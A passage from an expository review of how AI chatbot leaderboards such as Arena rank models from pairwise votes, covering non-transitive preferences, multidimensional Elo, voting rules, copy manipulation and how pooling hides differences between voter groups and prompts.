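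*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles in AlpacaEval, and the rankings changed with the choice of reference model, as they did in the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. The cycles remain, but each score then averages over many opponents instead of depending on a single reference model.

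*Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) examined 3,600 sets of verdicts from ten judges on Arena-Hard. Each set covered seven models and five questions, and some contained majority cycles. Many of these cycles could be noise, because with only five questions, changing the verdict on one can reverse a majority. A pattern that gives each model two numbers, which allows cycles, captured 89.2% of the variation in the log-odds.

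The clearest evidence distinguishing real cycles from noise comes from language models' own moral choices, not their judgments of answers. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), gpt-oss-20b chose which of two people to sacrifice. It picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The study controlled for prompt wording, option order and option labels, and intransitivity was still significant at the 1% level for every combination of model and dataset.

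## What can replace a single scale of quality?

A ranking method can represent a cycle if it gives each model several numbers instead of one. Another option is to apply a voting rule directly to the win matrix.

### Several numbers for each model

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, extended Elo in this way. In its simplest form, their multidimensional Elo gives each model i a score sᵢ and two further numbers, xᵢ and yᵢ:

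log-odds that i beats j = sᵢ − sⱼ + xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ

Each model's x and y values are its coordinates on a plane. The points below represent a rock-paper-scissors cycle among three models whose scores are all zero.

| Move | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Paper | −0.5 | −0.87 |

For rock against scissors, the extra term is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5), or 0.87, which gives rock a 70% chance of winning. The term is also 0.87 for scissors against paper and for paper against rock. Moving all three points twice as far from the centre quadruples the log-odds and raises each probability to 97%. The extra term gives a model an advantage over any other that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, so the advantages can form a cycle.

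The blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims proposed in 2016, works similarly. Each competitor has a "blade" for its strengths and a "chest" for its weaknesses, and the result depends on how each one's blade matches the other's chest. If the blade and chest are single numbers, one version of the model has the same extra term as above, with x as the blade and y as the chest.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to individual answers. In its general preference model, a language model reads a prompt and an answer and produces the answer's x and y values, or several such pairs. This approach has no separate score and doesn't need one, because setting y to 1 for every answer reduces the extra term to xᵢ − xⱼ, which is Bradley-Terry. A follow-up, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), splits preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

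### Do the extra numbers improve predictions?

They help where cycles are strong. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted both kinds of Elo to results among eight programs that play Go. Three formed a cycle: a version of AlphaGo that used a network to judge positions, another version that used a network to suggest moves, and an older program called Zen.

| Pair | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
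|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (positions) against AlphaGo (moves) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (moves) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (positions) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs, while multidimensional Elo picked the right one in all three. But both were fitted to known results, so this doesn't show how well they forecast. Multidimensional Elo also has two extra numbers for each of the eight programs, which gives it a lot of freedom to match only 28 win rates.

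Zhang and colleagues tested their model on new comparisons between answers, using cycles built from AI ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley-Terry got between 50% and 63% right. No consistent order can get more than two of the three preferences in a cycle right, so Bradley-Terry could score at most 67% and was sometimes close to that. The test shows that the model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show whether people's preferences contain them.

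On RewardBench, a general test of whether a model prefers the better of two answers, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small underlying language model but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. The researchers also trained chatbots using the two kinds of preference model and compared them on AlpacaEval. The chatbots trained with the general preference model had a higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, but a lower one in ten of them when answer length was adjusted for. Much of their advantage seems to have come from longer answers.

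Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and reported that general preference and blade-chest models predict held-out votes hardly any better than Bradley-Terry. This agrees with the earlier finding that allowing for cycles didn't help Elo on Arena.

Multidimensional Elo needs at least three numbers per model, so it takes more votes to estimate them well, and fitting a blade-chest model may not find the best values. These methods also don't produce a single order to publish. A site could rank models by s alone, but the list would hide the cycles that the other numbers capture.

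### Related models need a smaller correction

Bakshi and colleagues found a different fault in the single scale. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 untied battles against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other models imply a win rate of only 60.3%. The earlier example of the misspelt letters shows the same pattern.

To measure the effect, the researchers multiplied the score gap by a number that depends on how closely two models are related:

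log-odds that i beats j = kᵢⱼ × (sᵢ − sⱼ)

For unrelated models, k is 1. The estimated k is 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. In Thurstone's terms, it means that voters' reactions to two versions of a model have a correlation of about 0.47, if reactions to unrelated models are independent.

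The figure for versions depends on how ties are counted, and ties are more common between related models. It falls to 1.19 if each tie counts as half a win. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave a less precise result in the same direction.

This correction adds only three numbers for the whole leaderboard. The model with the higher score is always the favourite, so the correction can't produce a cycle, and there is still a single order to publish. Bakshi and colleagues used four to six extra numbers, including some for ties, and roughly halved the error in the predicted odds between related models, while the leaderboard order barely changed. They couldn't establish that the same correction improves the odds for newly released models.

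### Four voting rules on one table

Voting rules need no formula for win probabilities. Suppose four models have met in 100 battles per pair, with these results for the model in each row:

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 40% | 60% | 51.7% |
| B | 45% | – | 70% | 60% | 58.3% |
| C | 60% | 30% | – | 90% | 60.0% |
| D | 40% | 40% | 10% | – | 30.0% |

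A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while D loses to all three. Four well-known rules give four different results.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Ranks models by average win rate | C, B, A, D |
| Copeland | Counts majority wins minus majority losses | A, B and C tied, then D |
| Kemeny | Finds the order that agrees with the most votes | B, C, A, D |
| Maximal lottery | Finds a random mix of models that no model beats on average | A 57%, B 29%, C 14%, D 0% |

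Borda puts C first because C beat D heavily. Copeland ignores the size of each win, so it ties the three models in the cycle. Kemeny's order agrees with 385 of the 600 votes, and the next best order, A, B, C, D, agrees with 375. Kemeny ranks B above A despite A's narrow majority over B, which is the smallest majority in the cycle.

The maximal lottery favours A because only C beats A, and C loses heavily to B. If someone picked C to exploit A's large share of the mix, C's losses to B would cancel its gains against A.

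With real data, the rules often agree on the top and bottom places but not on those in between. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports a contest between AI agents in which several rules put the same agent first. Another agent came second under maximal lotteries, which the organisers applied repeatedly to get a full ranking, but sixth under Copeland.

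### Why Bradley-Terry agrees with Borda

If every pair of models has the same number of battles, Bradley-Terry ranks models by average win rate, as Tang and colleagues proved, so it agrees with Borda. The best-fitting scores make each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Because the logistic curve always rises, a model with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so it has more predicted wins and therefore more actual wins. Every model has the same number of battles, so more wins means a higher average win rate.

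For the table above, Bradley-Terry rates C above B by 9 Elo points, although voters preferred B in 70% of the battles between B and C. The two methods can disagree when some pairs of models have more battles than others.

The agreement with Borda means that Bradley-Terry can fail to rank a Condorcet winner (a model that beats every other by majority) first. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five voters. Two rank the options A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two. But all five voters prefer A to B, which gives A an average win rate of 70% and C 60%, so Elo ranks A first. Copeland, Kemeny and the maximal lottery all choose C.

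C is the better choice for someone deciding between A and C. A's higher average matters more to someone who wants to know how a model would do against a random opponent. A leaderboard has both kinds of reader, so neither rule seems right for all of them.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues treat ranking as a game in which two players each pick a model, and the payoff is the log-odds that one model beats the other. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Their method, Nash averaging, finds the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly across the models, then rates each model by its average log-odds of beating a model drawn from that mix. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), Nash averaging rediscovered maximal lotteries and extended them to other kinds of payoff.

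In the table above, Nash averaging gives A, B and C the same rating and puts D 113 Elo points lower. This describes a cycle accurately, but it doesn't help a buyer much in choosing among the top three.

The mix can also change abruptly, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. If A had beaten B in 51 of their 100 battles, the maximal lottery would give A a 65% share. If A had won 49, a difference that chance could easily produce, B would beat every other model and receive a 100% share.

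### Approximating Kemeny's order

Kemeny's rule is stable in that example, with B first either way, but it is hard to compute. Sixteen models can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, so *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) ranked 16 candidates with an approximation, Soft Condorcet Optimization.

Lanctot and colleagues designed this method to find ratings θ that put as few votes as possible on the wrong side. Each vote for a over b has a cost:

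cost = 1 / (1 + exp((θₐ − θ_b)/τ))

The loss for a vote preferring a to b is near 0 if a's rating is far above b's, 0.5 if the two are equal and near 1 if a's is far below. The constant τ sets how quickly the loss changes with the rating gap. In Bradley-Terry, the loss from an upset keeps rising with the score gap, so a few surprising votes can change the scores a lot. With a cap of 1 instead, the total loss is close to the number of votes that contradict the ranking, which is what Kemeny's rule minimises. The best solution provably gives any Condorcet winner the maximum rating.

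The usual method of making small improvements isn't guaranteed to find that solution, because it can get stuck at a worse one. On 865 sets of rankings with up to ten options, its results were still close to Kemeny's order. For each number of options, at most 4.3% of pairs were in a different order on average. With more than 500 options, the method put the Condorcet winner first in only 56% of the cases that had one.

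Lanctot and colleagues also predicted the results of Diplomacy, a board game for seven players. Each game puts 21 pairs of players in order. The method got 8.10 pairs wrong on average, against 8.34 for both Elo and Copeland. This small advantage is probably overstated. The researchers trained and tested the method on separate games, but 8.10 is the lowest test error it reached at any point in training, and the error rose afterwards. A variant of the method did slightly better, at 8.05, although it puts A first in the five-voter example, as Elo does.

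### Adding copies of a model

Suppose C's developer enters an identical copy of C into the four-model table. The copy gets the same results as C against the other models and wins half its battles with C.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | C, B, A, D | B, C and its copy, A, D |
| Copeland | A, B and C tied, then D | B, C and its copy, A, D |
| Kemeny | B, C, A, D | B, C and its copy, A, D |
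| Maximal lottery | A 57%, B 29%, C 14% | A 57%, B 29%, C and its copy 7% each |

B overtakes C under Borda because B now has two opponents that it beats 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry also moves B above C if every pair of models has the same number of battles. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* notes that multidimensional Elo scores can also be manipulated by adding copies.

Adding one copy of C doesn't change Kemeny's order, but adding four copies of A would make A's narrow majority over B count five times, and C would replace B in first place. The maximal lottery, by contrast, is unaffected by any number of copies, which share the original's probability. Nash averaging has the same property.

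That guarantee covers only exact copies. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested the effect of adding up to 1,000 near-copies of prompts instead of models. Elo ratings became increasingly skewed, while ratings from a game equilibrium changed gradually. The votes came from a language model that may have favoured its own family, so the test is better evidence about the methods than about the models they ranked.

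Ignoring copies also has a drawback. If many users ask for the same thing, that may be a good reason to give it more weight, and a rule that ignores repetition can't do so.

Entering copies of a model can help a developer even if Bradley-Terry describes voters perfectly. Each copy collects its own votes, so each has a separate chance of a lucky score. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the "lottery ticket" effect in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. If two developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. If one of them also enters a copy, that developer's chance rises to two thirds.

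To remove this advantage, Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models. If the votes contradict a developer's ranking, all the models involved would get the lowest of their scores, so a copy would not benefit from a lucky score. They prove that under this rule, the most a developer could gain by entering copies shrinks as votes accumulate.

### The case for one scale

Lanctot and colleagues propose an alternative to Elo, but they acknowledge that Elo is simple, estimates the win rate between any two competitors, and can update after a single game. The Copeland and Kemeny voting methods rank competitors but don't estimate win rates.

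A single scale also needs much less data. Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 had 427 models, which a Bradley-Terry fit describes with 426 gaps between scores. Multidimensional Elo would add at least two numbers per model, and a complete win matrix has 90,951 win rates. Even if Arena had spread its 9.2 million votes evenly, each pair would have received only about 100. With that many votes, a model with a true win rate of 52% against another would lose most of their battles about a third of the time, and Copeland would count this as a full defeat. Bradley-Terry is less affected by such chance results because it uses each model's results against all its opponents.

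A single scale can also predict well outside Arena, even where Bradley-Terry is wrong. Tang and colleagues found that in games including chess, tennis, Scrabble and Go, Elo and similar systems predicted the next result better than either the version of Elo that allows for cycles or each pair's past results against each other.

Neither extra numbers nor a different voting rule seems worthwhile for Arena's votes if the aim is a general ranking. For a choice between two closely related models, though, their direct battles are a better guide than their scores.

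## What does a pooled ranking hide when voters and prompts differ?

A Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes assumes rater homogeneity, so it gives each pair of models one win probability, regardless of who votes or what they ask. This assumption fails, for example, if two equally large groups of voters compare models A and B, and the first group prefers A 90% of the time but the second only 30%.

| Votes | A's win rate | A's lead in Elo points |
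|---|---|---|
| First group | 90% | 382 |
| Second group | 30% | −147 |
| Both groups pooled | 60% | 70 |

The pooled lead describes neither group. A reader from the second group would conclude that A is slightly better, although her group usually prefers B. The pooled lead also differs from the average of the groups' leads, which is 117 points, because pooling averages win rates, and near 0% or 100% a small change in win rate means a large change in points. If the first group preferred A 99% of the time, its lead would more than double to 798 points, but the pooled lead would rise only to 104.

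The pooled lead also depends on how many votes each group casts.

| First group's share of the votes | A's pooled win rate | A's pooled lead |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | −56 |
| 33% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | 70 |
| 80% | 78% | 220 |

Pooling votes can make Bradley-Terry fit poorly even when the groups agree on the order. Suppose one group prefers A to B and B to C 90% of the time, and another does so 60% of the time. If each group follows Bradley-Terry exactly, the first prefers A to C 98.8% of the time and the second 69.2%. With equally many votes from each group, the pooled rates are 75% for A over B, 75% for B over C and 84% for A over C. Bradley-Terry would predict 90% for A over C from the first two rates. When the groups disagree on the order, pooling can produce a cycle, as in Condorcet's example.

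### Noise, people and prompts

Model A can have a 60% win rate over model B for several reasons. Every voter might have a 60% chance of picking A each time, 60% of voters might always prefer A, or A might give the better answer to 60% of prompts. If each person votes once, on a different prompt, the totals look the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires multiple votes per person and per prompt.

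| Source of variation | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in one person's votes | Show her the same two answers again | More votes, or more careful ones |
| Disagreement between people | Show the same two answers to many people | Separate rankings, or a decision about how much each group counts |
| Differences between prompts | Have the same people vote on many kinds of prompt | Rankings by topic, or a mix of prompts that matches the reader's own use |

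*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates the first two rows by treating inattention and mistakes as noise to remove, and disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences as signal to keep. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that people disagreed about two answers for reasons such as formatting, personal taste and whether a model should refuse a request. More careful voting would not remove these causes. The sources of disagreement can also interact. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that members of different groups may read an ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

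People can be consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, and later saw some pairs again in the opposite order. Their own ratings were very stable, but agreement between people on overall similarity was only 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Preferences may behave differently from similarity ratings.

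### How far the crowd agrees with experts

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of Arena's votes by asking two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, to judge battles that users had already voted on. The experts didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per battle. Each column below covers 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model.

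| Who agreed | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 73% | 74% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 78% | 83% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 90% | 79% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between the experts to prompts with no correct answer, and the crowd's lower agreement mainly to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

The agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because the battles were lopsided. The crowd preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, and expert 1 preferred it 89% of the time. Ignoring ties, two people voting randomly at those rates would agree in 75% of battles, slightly more than the 73% in the table. The other three comparisons between crowd and expert beat this baseline by about 5 to 12 percentage points.

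The crowd picked the same overall winner as the experts, but by a smaller margin. Its votes put GPT-4-Turbo about 254 Elo points ahead of Llama-2-13B, while the experts' votes put it 329 and 370 points ahead. More votes of the same kind wouldn't close that gap.

### Differences between topics

Chiang and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics.

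| Topic | GPT-4's win rate | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Python game programming | 97% | 585 |
| SQL database queries | 73% | 176 |
| Poetry | 67% | 120 |
| Travel planning | 58% | 58 |
| Film recommendations | 53% | 23 |

With only 30 prompts per topic, the margin of error for a win rate near 50% is about 18 percentage points, so the order of the lower rows is uncertain. The difference between programming games and recommending films is far too large to be chance. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, may have favoured models from its own family, but that wouldn't explain why the lead varied so much by topic. A pooled score would hide the fact that someone who wants film recommendations could use either model.

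### Differences between populations

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 recruited participants, born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 models in late 2023. They rated up to four answers to each opening prompt, and the researchers turned these ratings into pairwise battles. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. The small open model Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well when participants raised controversial subjects but badly when they could ask about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

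Some of these shifts are probably noise. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people varied enough to leave the order of the top ten models unclear, and some of their regional groups were small. Near-identical prompts give better evidence of real disagreement, because the researchers found that people who entered them still differed in their preferences. One such group, who asked whether God exists, included seven religious and seven non-religious people.

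A much larger study found that rankings varied more with age than with ethnicity or politics. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected votes on 28 models from 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. They work for Prolific, which recruited the participants. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth.

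Participants chose their own topics, so part of the age difference may come from their prompts. Many of the lower-ranked models also had nearly equal scores, so they could easily swap ranks.

Scale AI's leaderboard, Showdown, breaks its votes down by continent, language and age. Gu's *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (2025) reports that ChatGPT led in Europe, while Claude and ChatGPT tied for first elsewhere. Gemini tied with them in Africa and Oceania, and among users over 50. These ties may reflect the number of votes more than users' preferences. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking rule, previously used by Arena, that favours models with wide confidence intervals. Africa had 8.6% of the users and Oceania 2.1%, so their intervals should be wide. If Gu's comparison uses this rule, more models would tie for first there even if everyone had the same preferences.

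*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a comparison of models on marketing tasks, found little variation between groups of voters. Australian and British participants tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat while Americans preferred OpenAI's o3, but age and gender made no significant difference to the order. The best and worst models were usually within about 52 Elo points of each other, so the groups had little to disagree about.

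At the other extreme, *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the personal rankings of 115 active Arena users had an average correlation with the pooled ranking of only 0.04 using Bradley-Terry and 0.43 using Elo. These figures seem to overstate how much the users disagree. One person casts too few votes to rank dozens of models reliably, so even people with identical tastes would get very different personal rankings. A better baseline would be the correlation for simulated voters who all follow the pooled ranking and cast as many votes as the real users.

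### Are global leaderboards misleading?

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, make the broadest case against pooling. They used a public Arena dataset with 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. They fitted one Bradley-Terry ranking to all the votes and 388 more to subsets with at least 50 votes each. Each subset covered a language, a language family, a type of task or a combination, such as creative writing in Portuguese.

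They report four main findings:

- About 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, because an opposite vote on the same pair offsets each of them.
- The pooled ranking gives the actual winner at least a 70% chance in only about one vote in ten.
- The pooled top five move by 5 to 14 places on average between language families. Grok 4, third overall, comes last for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic.
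- Rankings for a single language or language family spread the models much further apart than the pooled ranking does, and they fit their own group's votes better.

The first two findings would be unsurprising even if all voters were interchangeable. When two models are fairly close, most of their votes cancel. If A wins 64 of 100 battles against B, B's 36 wins cancel 36 of A's, so 72% of the votes cancel. Predicting a 70% win rate requires a lead of 147 points, and the whole pooled ranking spans only 277. If voters split 55 to 45 on a pair, a ranking that predicts 55% is correct for that pair.

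The paper also understates some of the gaps. It notes that the top 50 models on Arena's website in May 2026 were within 50 points of one another and gives the leader a 53% chance of beating the 50th. The chance is 57% on Arena's scale, because the scale uses powers of 10 and the paper's conversion uses powers of e. In the paper's pooled fit, the first and 50th models are 268 points apart, which would mean an 82% win probability on Arena's scale.

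The findings about language are more interesting, but they rest on small samples. Fifty votes can't reliably determine the 51 gaps between 52 models. Sparse results can also inflate the gaps, as the example of Birch and Cedar showed, so a wide spread may just reflect too few votes. In Moondra and colleagues' example from Italian creative writing, voters preferred one of Meta's Llama 4 models to GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 to an Amazon model. The fit ranks all four models, even though nobody compared a model from one pair with a model from the other.

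Each ranking was also scored on the votes used to fit it, which favours small groups. Random groups of votes gave smaller spreads than the language groups, but that rules out this effect only if the random groups were just as small. A fairer test would be to fit a language's ranking to half its votes and check whether it predicts the other half better than the pooled ranking does.

### A small set of rankings

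Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single ranking with a "portfolio", a small set of rankings chosen so that at least one of them predicts each vote well. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the losing model a chance of winning no higher than a chosen threshold, λ. With λ at 0.35, for example, the ranking must give the winner at least a 65% chance. A simple algorithm builds the portfolio by repeatedly adding the ranking that covers the most remaining votes. Integer programming is slower but sometimes finds a smaller set.

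Five rankings together covered over 96% of the votes, while the pooled ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. One such set has rankings for Thai, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code, and Romanian questions that need specialist knowledge. The paper concludes that the vast majority of users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

Coverage can't support that conclusion, because the ranking can be chosen after the vote is known. Any ranking with enormous gaps, together with its reverse, covers every possible vote. Five random orders with enormous gaps would cover about 97% of votes, roughly the same share as the paper's five rankings.

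The paper also builds portfolios of models. A portfolio of six covered roughly two to three times as many votes as the top six in the pooled ranking, depending on the algorithm. But each vote compares only two models, so the method infers the voter's opinion of the others from the same subset rankings.

Publishing several rankings could still help readers if they know in advance which one applies to them. A Thai speaker can look up a Thai ranking before choosing a model, but she can't pick a ranking by whether it matches her next vote, because she hasn't cast that vote yet.

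### Whom do Arena's voters represent?

Arena's pooled ranking reflects the preferences of people who visit the site and choose to vote, and it gives the most weight to those who vote most often. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models. They also warned that prompts from a chat website may not reflect how businesses or specialists use models.

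Other arenas attract different users, though none has users who are representative of the public. Showdown's users have a median age of 31, and 89% have a degree. Only 12% of its prompts are about coding. *compar:IA* (2026) explains that the French government runs an arena for a mainly French-speaking audience because participation elsewhere is heavily concentrated in English. That arena had collected 137,293 decisive French battles on 116 models by July 2026, according to *What Wins a Vote?*, but users had picked the two models themselves in 19% of its decisive votes.

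A single model's rank can depend heavily on who votes and how the comparison is set up. Petrova and colleagues placed Magistral Medium in the group just behind their top two models, but it came last of 52 in the pooled fit by Moondra and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in both. The voters are one possible reason for Magistral Medium's different ranks. The conversations are another, since Petrova and colleagues required at least three turns and their participants asked about health more than any other topic.

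### The case for a pooled ranking

The pooled 60% in the two-group example still describes the voters as a whole. If a company has to give all its customers the same model, and they resemble these voters, A will suit 60% of them and B 40%. Knowing each customer's group would help only if the company could offer both models, in which case giving A to the first group and B to the second would suit 80%.

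Even the best single choice of model may not be most people's favourite. In Kirk and colleagues' American sample, no model had more than a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four they saw.

Pooling also makes better use of scarce votes. Splitting them into ten equal groups makes each group's confidence intervals about three times as wide, so separate rankings are useful only if the groups differ by more than the added noise. For a language with few votes, the pooled ranking may well be the better guide even if its speakers have somewhat different tastes.

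A pooled score therefore estimates the average preference of one population on one mix of prompts, and readers need to know both to use it properly. Petrova and colleagues name their population and weight their results to match British and American census data. In the two-group example, suppose the first group casts 80% of the votes but makes up half of the population. The raw votes give A a lead of 220 points, and weighting the groups equally brings it back to 70.

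Weighting works only for characteristics that the arena records, and it assumes that the voters in each group resemble the people in that group who don't vote. Arena's public dataset includes the language and task of each prompt, so outsiders could reweight the votes to match their own mix of uses, but they can't reweight by age or country because the dataset doesn't identify the voters.

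## How can a ranking account for the voter, the prompt and the style of the answer?

A ranking can allow for differences between voters, prompts and answers by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that i beats j = sᵢ − sⱼ + voter term + prompt term + style term

With all three added terms at zero, this is ordinary Bradley-Terry. Each term measures how much the voter, the prompt or the style of the answers shifts the vote towards one of the two models, apart from their overall quality. For example, suppose two models each write a letter to a landlord, and model A leads model B by 70 Elo points overall. A gains 50 points because this voter likes its tone, but loses 30 because B is better at legal questions and 40 because B's letter is longer. A's lead in this battle is then 50 points, which gives it a 57% chance of winning. A strict voter or a difficult prompt needs no term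 if it affects both letters equally.

Arena has published a general version, a logistic regression in which every part of a competitor that might affect the result has its own coefficient. One project used it to rank AI models along with their tools and software frameworks. The fit also penalises large coefficients, so that a handful of chance results can't produce an enormous estimated effect.

### Reliable and unreliable voters

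Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and three colleagues proposed in 2013, gives each voter k a reliability ηₖ. This is the chance that her vote follows the Bradley-Terry prediction instead of reversing it:

P(voter k picks i) = ηₖ × P(i beats j) + (1 − ηₖ) × P(j beats i)

A voter with reliability η = 1 follows Bradley-Terry exactly, and one with η = 0.5 votes at random. If A should win 75% of the time, a voter with η = 0.8 picks it with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65%. A 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of 191 points and a 65% win rate to a lead of 108, so this voter's term is 108 − 191, or −83. The method estimates the reliabilities and the scores together.

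Liu and colleagues' am-ELO has a similar aim but multiplies the score gap by the voter's ability, so any voter with a positive ability will nearly always pick the better model if the gap is large enough. Under Crowd-BT, by contrast, a voter with η = 0.8 picks the worse model at least 20% of the time, however large the gap, as might happen if they sometimes click the wrong button.

Neither method can distinguish a mistake from a minority taste. Suppose 100 people each vote many times between A and B. Seventy of them pick A 90% of the time, and the other thirty pick B 90% of the time. A wins 66% of the votes, so Bradley-Terry puts it 115 points ahead. Crowd-BT can fit both groups perfectly by giving the majority a reliability of 1 and the minority a reliability of 0. A's lead is then 382 points, which reflects only the majority's preference, and each minority vote for B counts as evidence for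 A. If the method doesn't allow reliabilities below 0.5, the minority gets 0.5 and its votes have no effect, so the ranking still reflects only the majority's preference.

A very low reliability is at least a warning sign, because a careless voter would be near 0.5. But as with am-ELO, a voter with consistent but unusual tastes can also look careless. For example, she might always prefer the shorter letter and so agree with the crowd in half her battles.

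Reliability models therefore suit questions with a right answer, such as which of two translations has more errors. On an arena, they need other evidence that the voters they discount are careless.

### Groups of voters and individual voters

A mixture model assumes that voters belong to a few groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. When a voter compares two AI models, the voter term is the difference between the score gap in that voter's group and the gap in the general scores. The mixture model infers the groups from how each person votes, so they don't have to be labeled in advance.

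This requires more than one vote per person. In the previous section's example, half the voters pick A 90% of the time and half pick it 30% of the time, so A wins 60% of the pooled votes. The table compares these voters with a population in which everyone picks A 60% of the time, with each person in both groups voting twice on the pair.

| One person's two votes | Everyone at 60% | Half at 90%, half at 30% |
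|---|---|---|
| Both for A | 36% | 45% |
| One for each | 48% | 30% |
| Both for B | 16% | 25% |

The pairs of votes show that people in the second group are more consistent, and also which group each person probably belongs to. Someone who picks A twice has a 90% chance of being in the first group, and someone who picks B twice has a 98% chance of being in the second. The fit alternates between estimating these chances and refitting each group's scores, weighting each vote by the voter's chance of belonging to that group.

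At the other extreme, every voter can have her own scores, but two or three votes can't determine them. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each voter's estimate towards the average unless she has cast enough votes to justify a difference. For a pair of fairly equal models, the weight on her own votes is roughly:

weight = τ² / (τ² + 4/n)

Here n is the number of times she has voted on the pair, and τ is the standard deviation of voters' true personal leads, in log-odds. If τ is equivalent to 100 Elo points, her own votes get a weight of 20% after three votes, 50% after 12 and 80% after 50. If she has picked A five times and B seven times, A is 58 points behind on her votes alone. If A is 70 points ahead on the crowd's votes, her shrunken estimate has A about 6 points ahead.

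Shrinkage is fairer to a dissenter than Crowd-BT because it never reverses her votes, and her estimate depends more on those votes as she casts more of them. But Arena's early data had only 2.7 votes per person, usually on different pairs, so nearly everyone's estimate would stay close to the average.

### One list for several groups

A site that publishes a single list could still try to include something for each large group. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows why Bradley-Terry can't ensure this. In its first example population, 60% of users rank six models A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. The second population has ten equal groups, each with A, B or C as its favourite and F in fourth place. In both populations, the model with the earlier letter wins every pairing 60% to 40%.

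Both populations produce the same win matrix, so Bradley-Terry gives them the same ranking, with A, B and C on top. In the first population, those are the three models that 40% of users like least, while in the second they include every user's favourite. The voting rules in an earlier section can't distinguish the two populations either, because they also use only the win matrix.

Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a fairness condition from research on electing committees. A list of k models is locally stable if, for every model left out, at most 1/k of users prefer it to everything on the list. A ranking meets the condition if its top one, top two, top three and so on are all stable. Here are some lists for the first population:

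| List | Largest share allowed | Largest share preferring one outside model to the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 40% |
| A, B | 50% | 40% |
| A, B, C | 33% | 40% |
| A, B, F | 33% | 0% |

The Bradley-Terry top three fails the condition, but replacing C with F produces a list that meets it. The condition doesn't restrict which model comes first, because the limit for a list of one is 100%.

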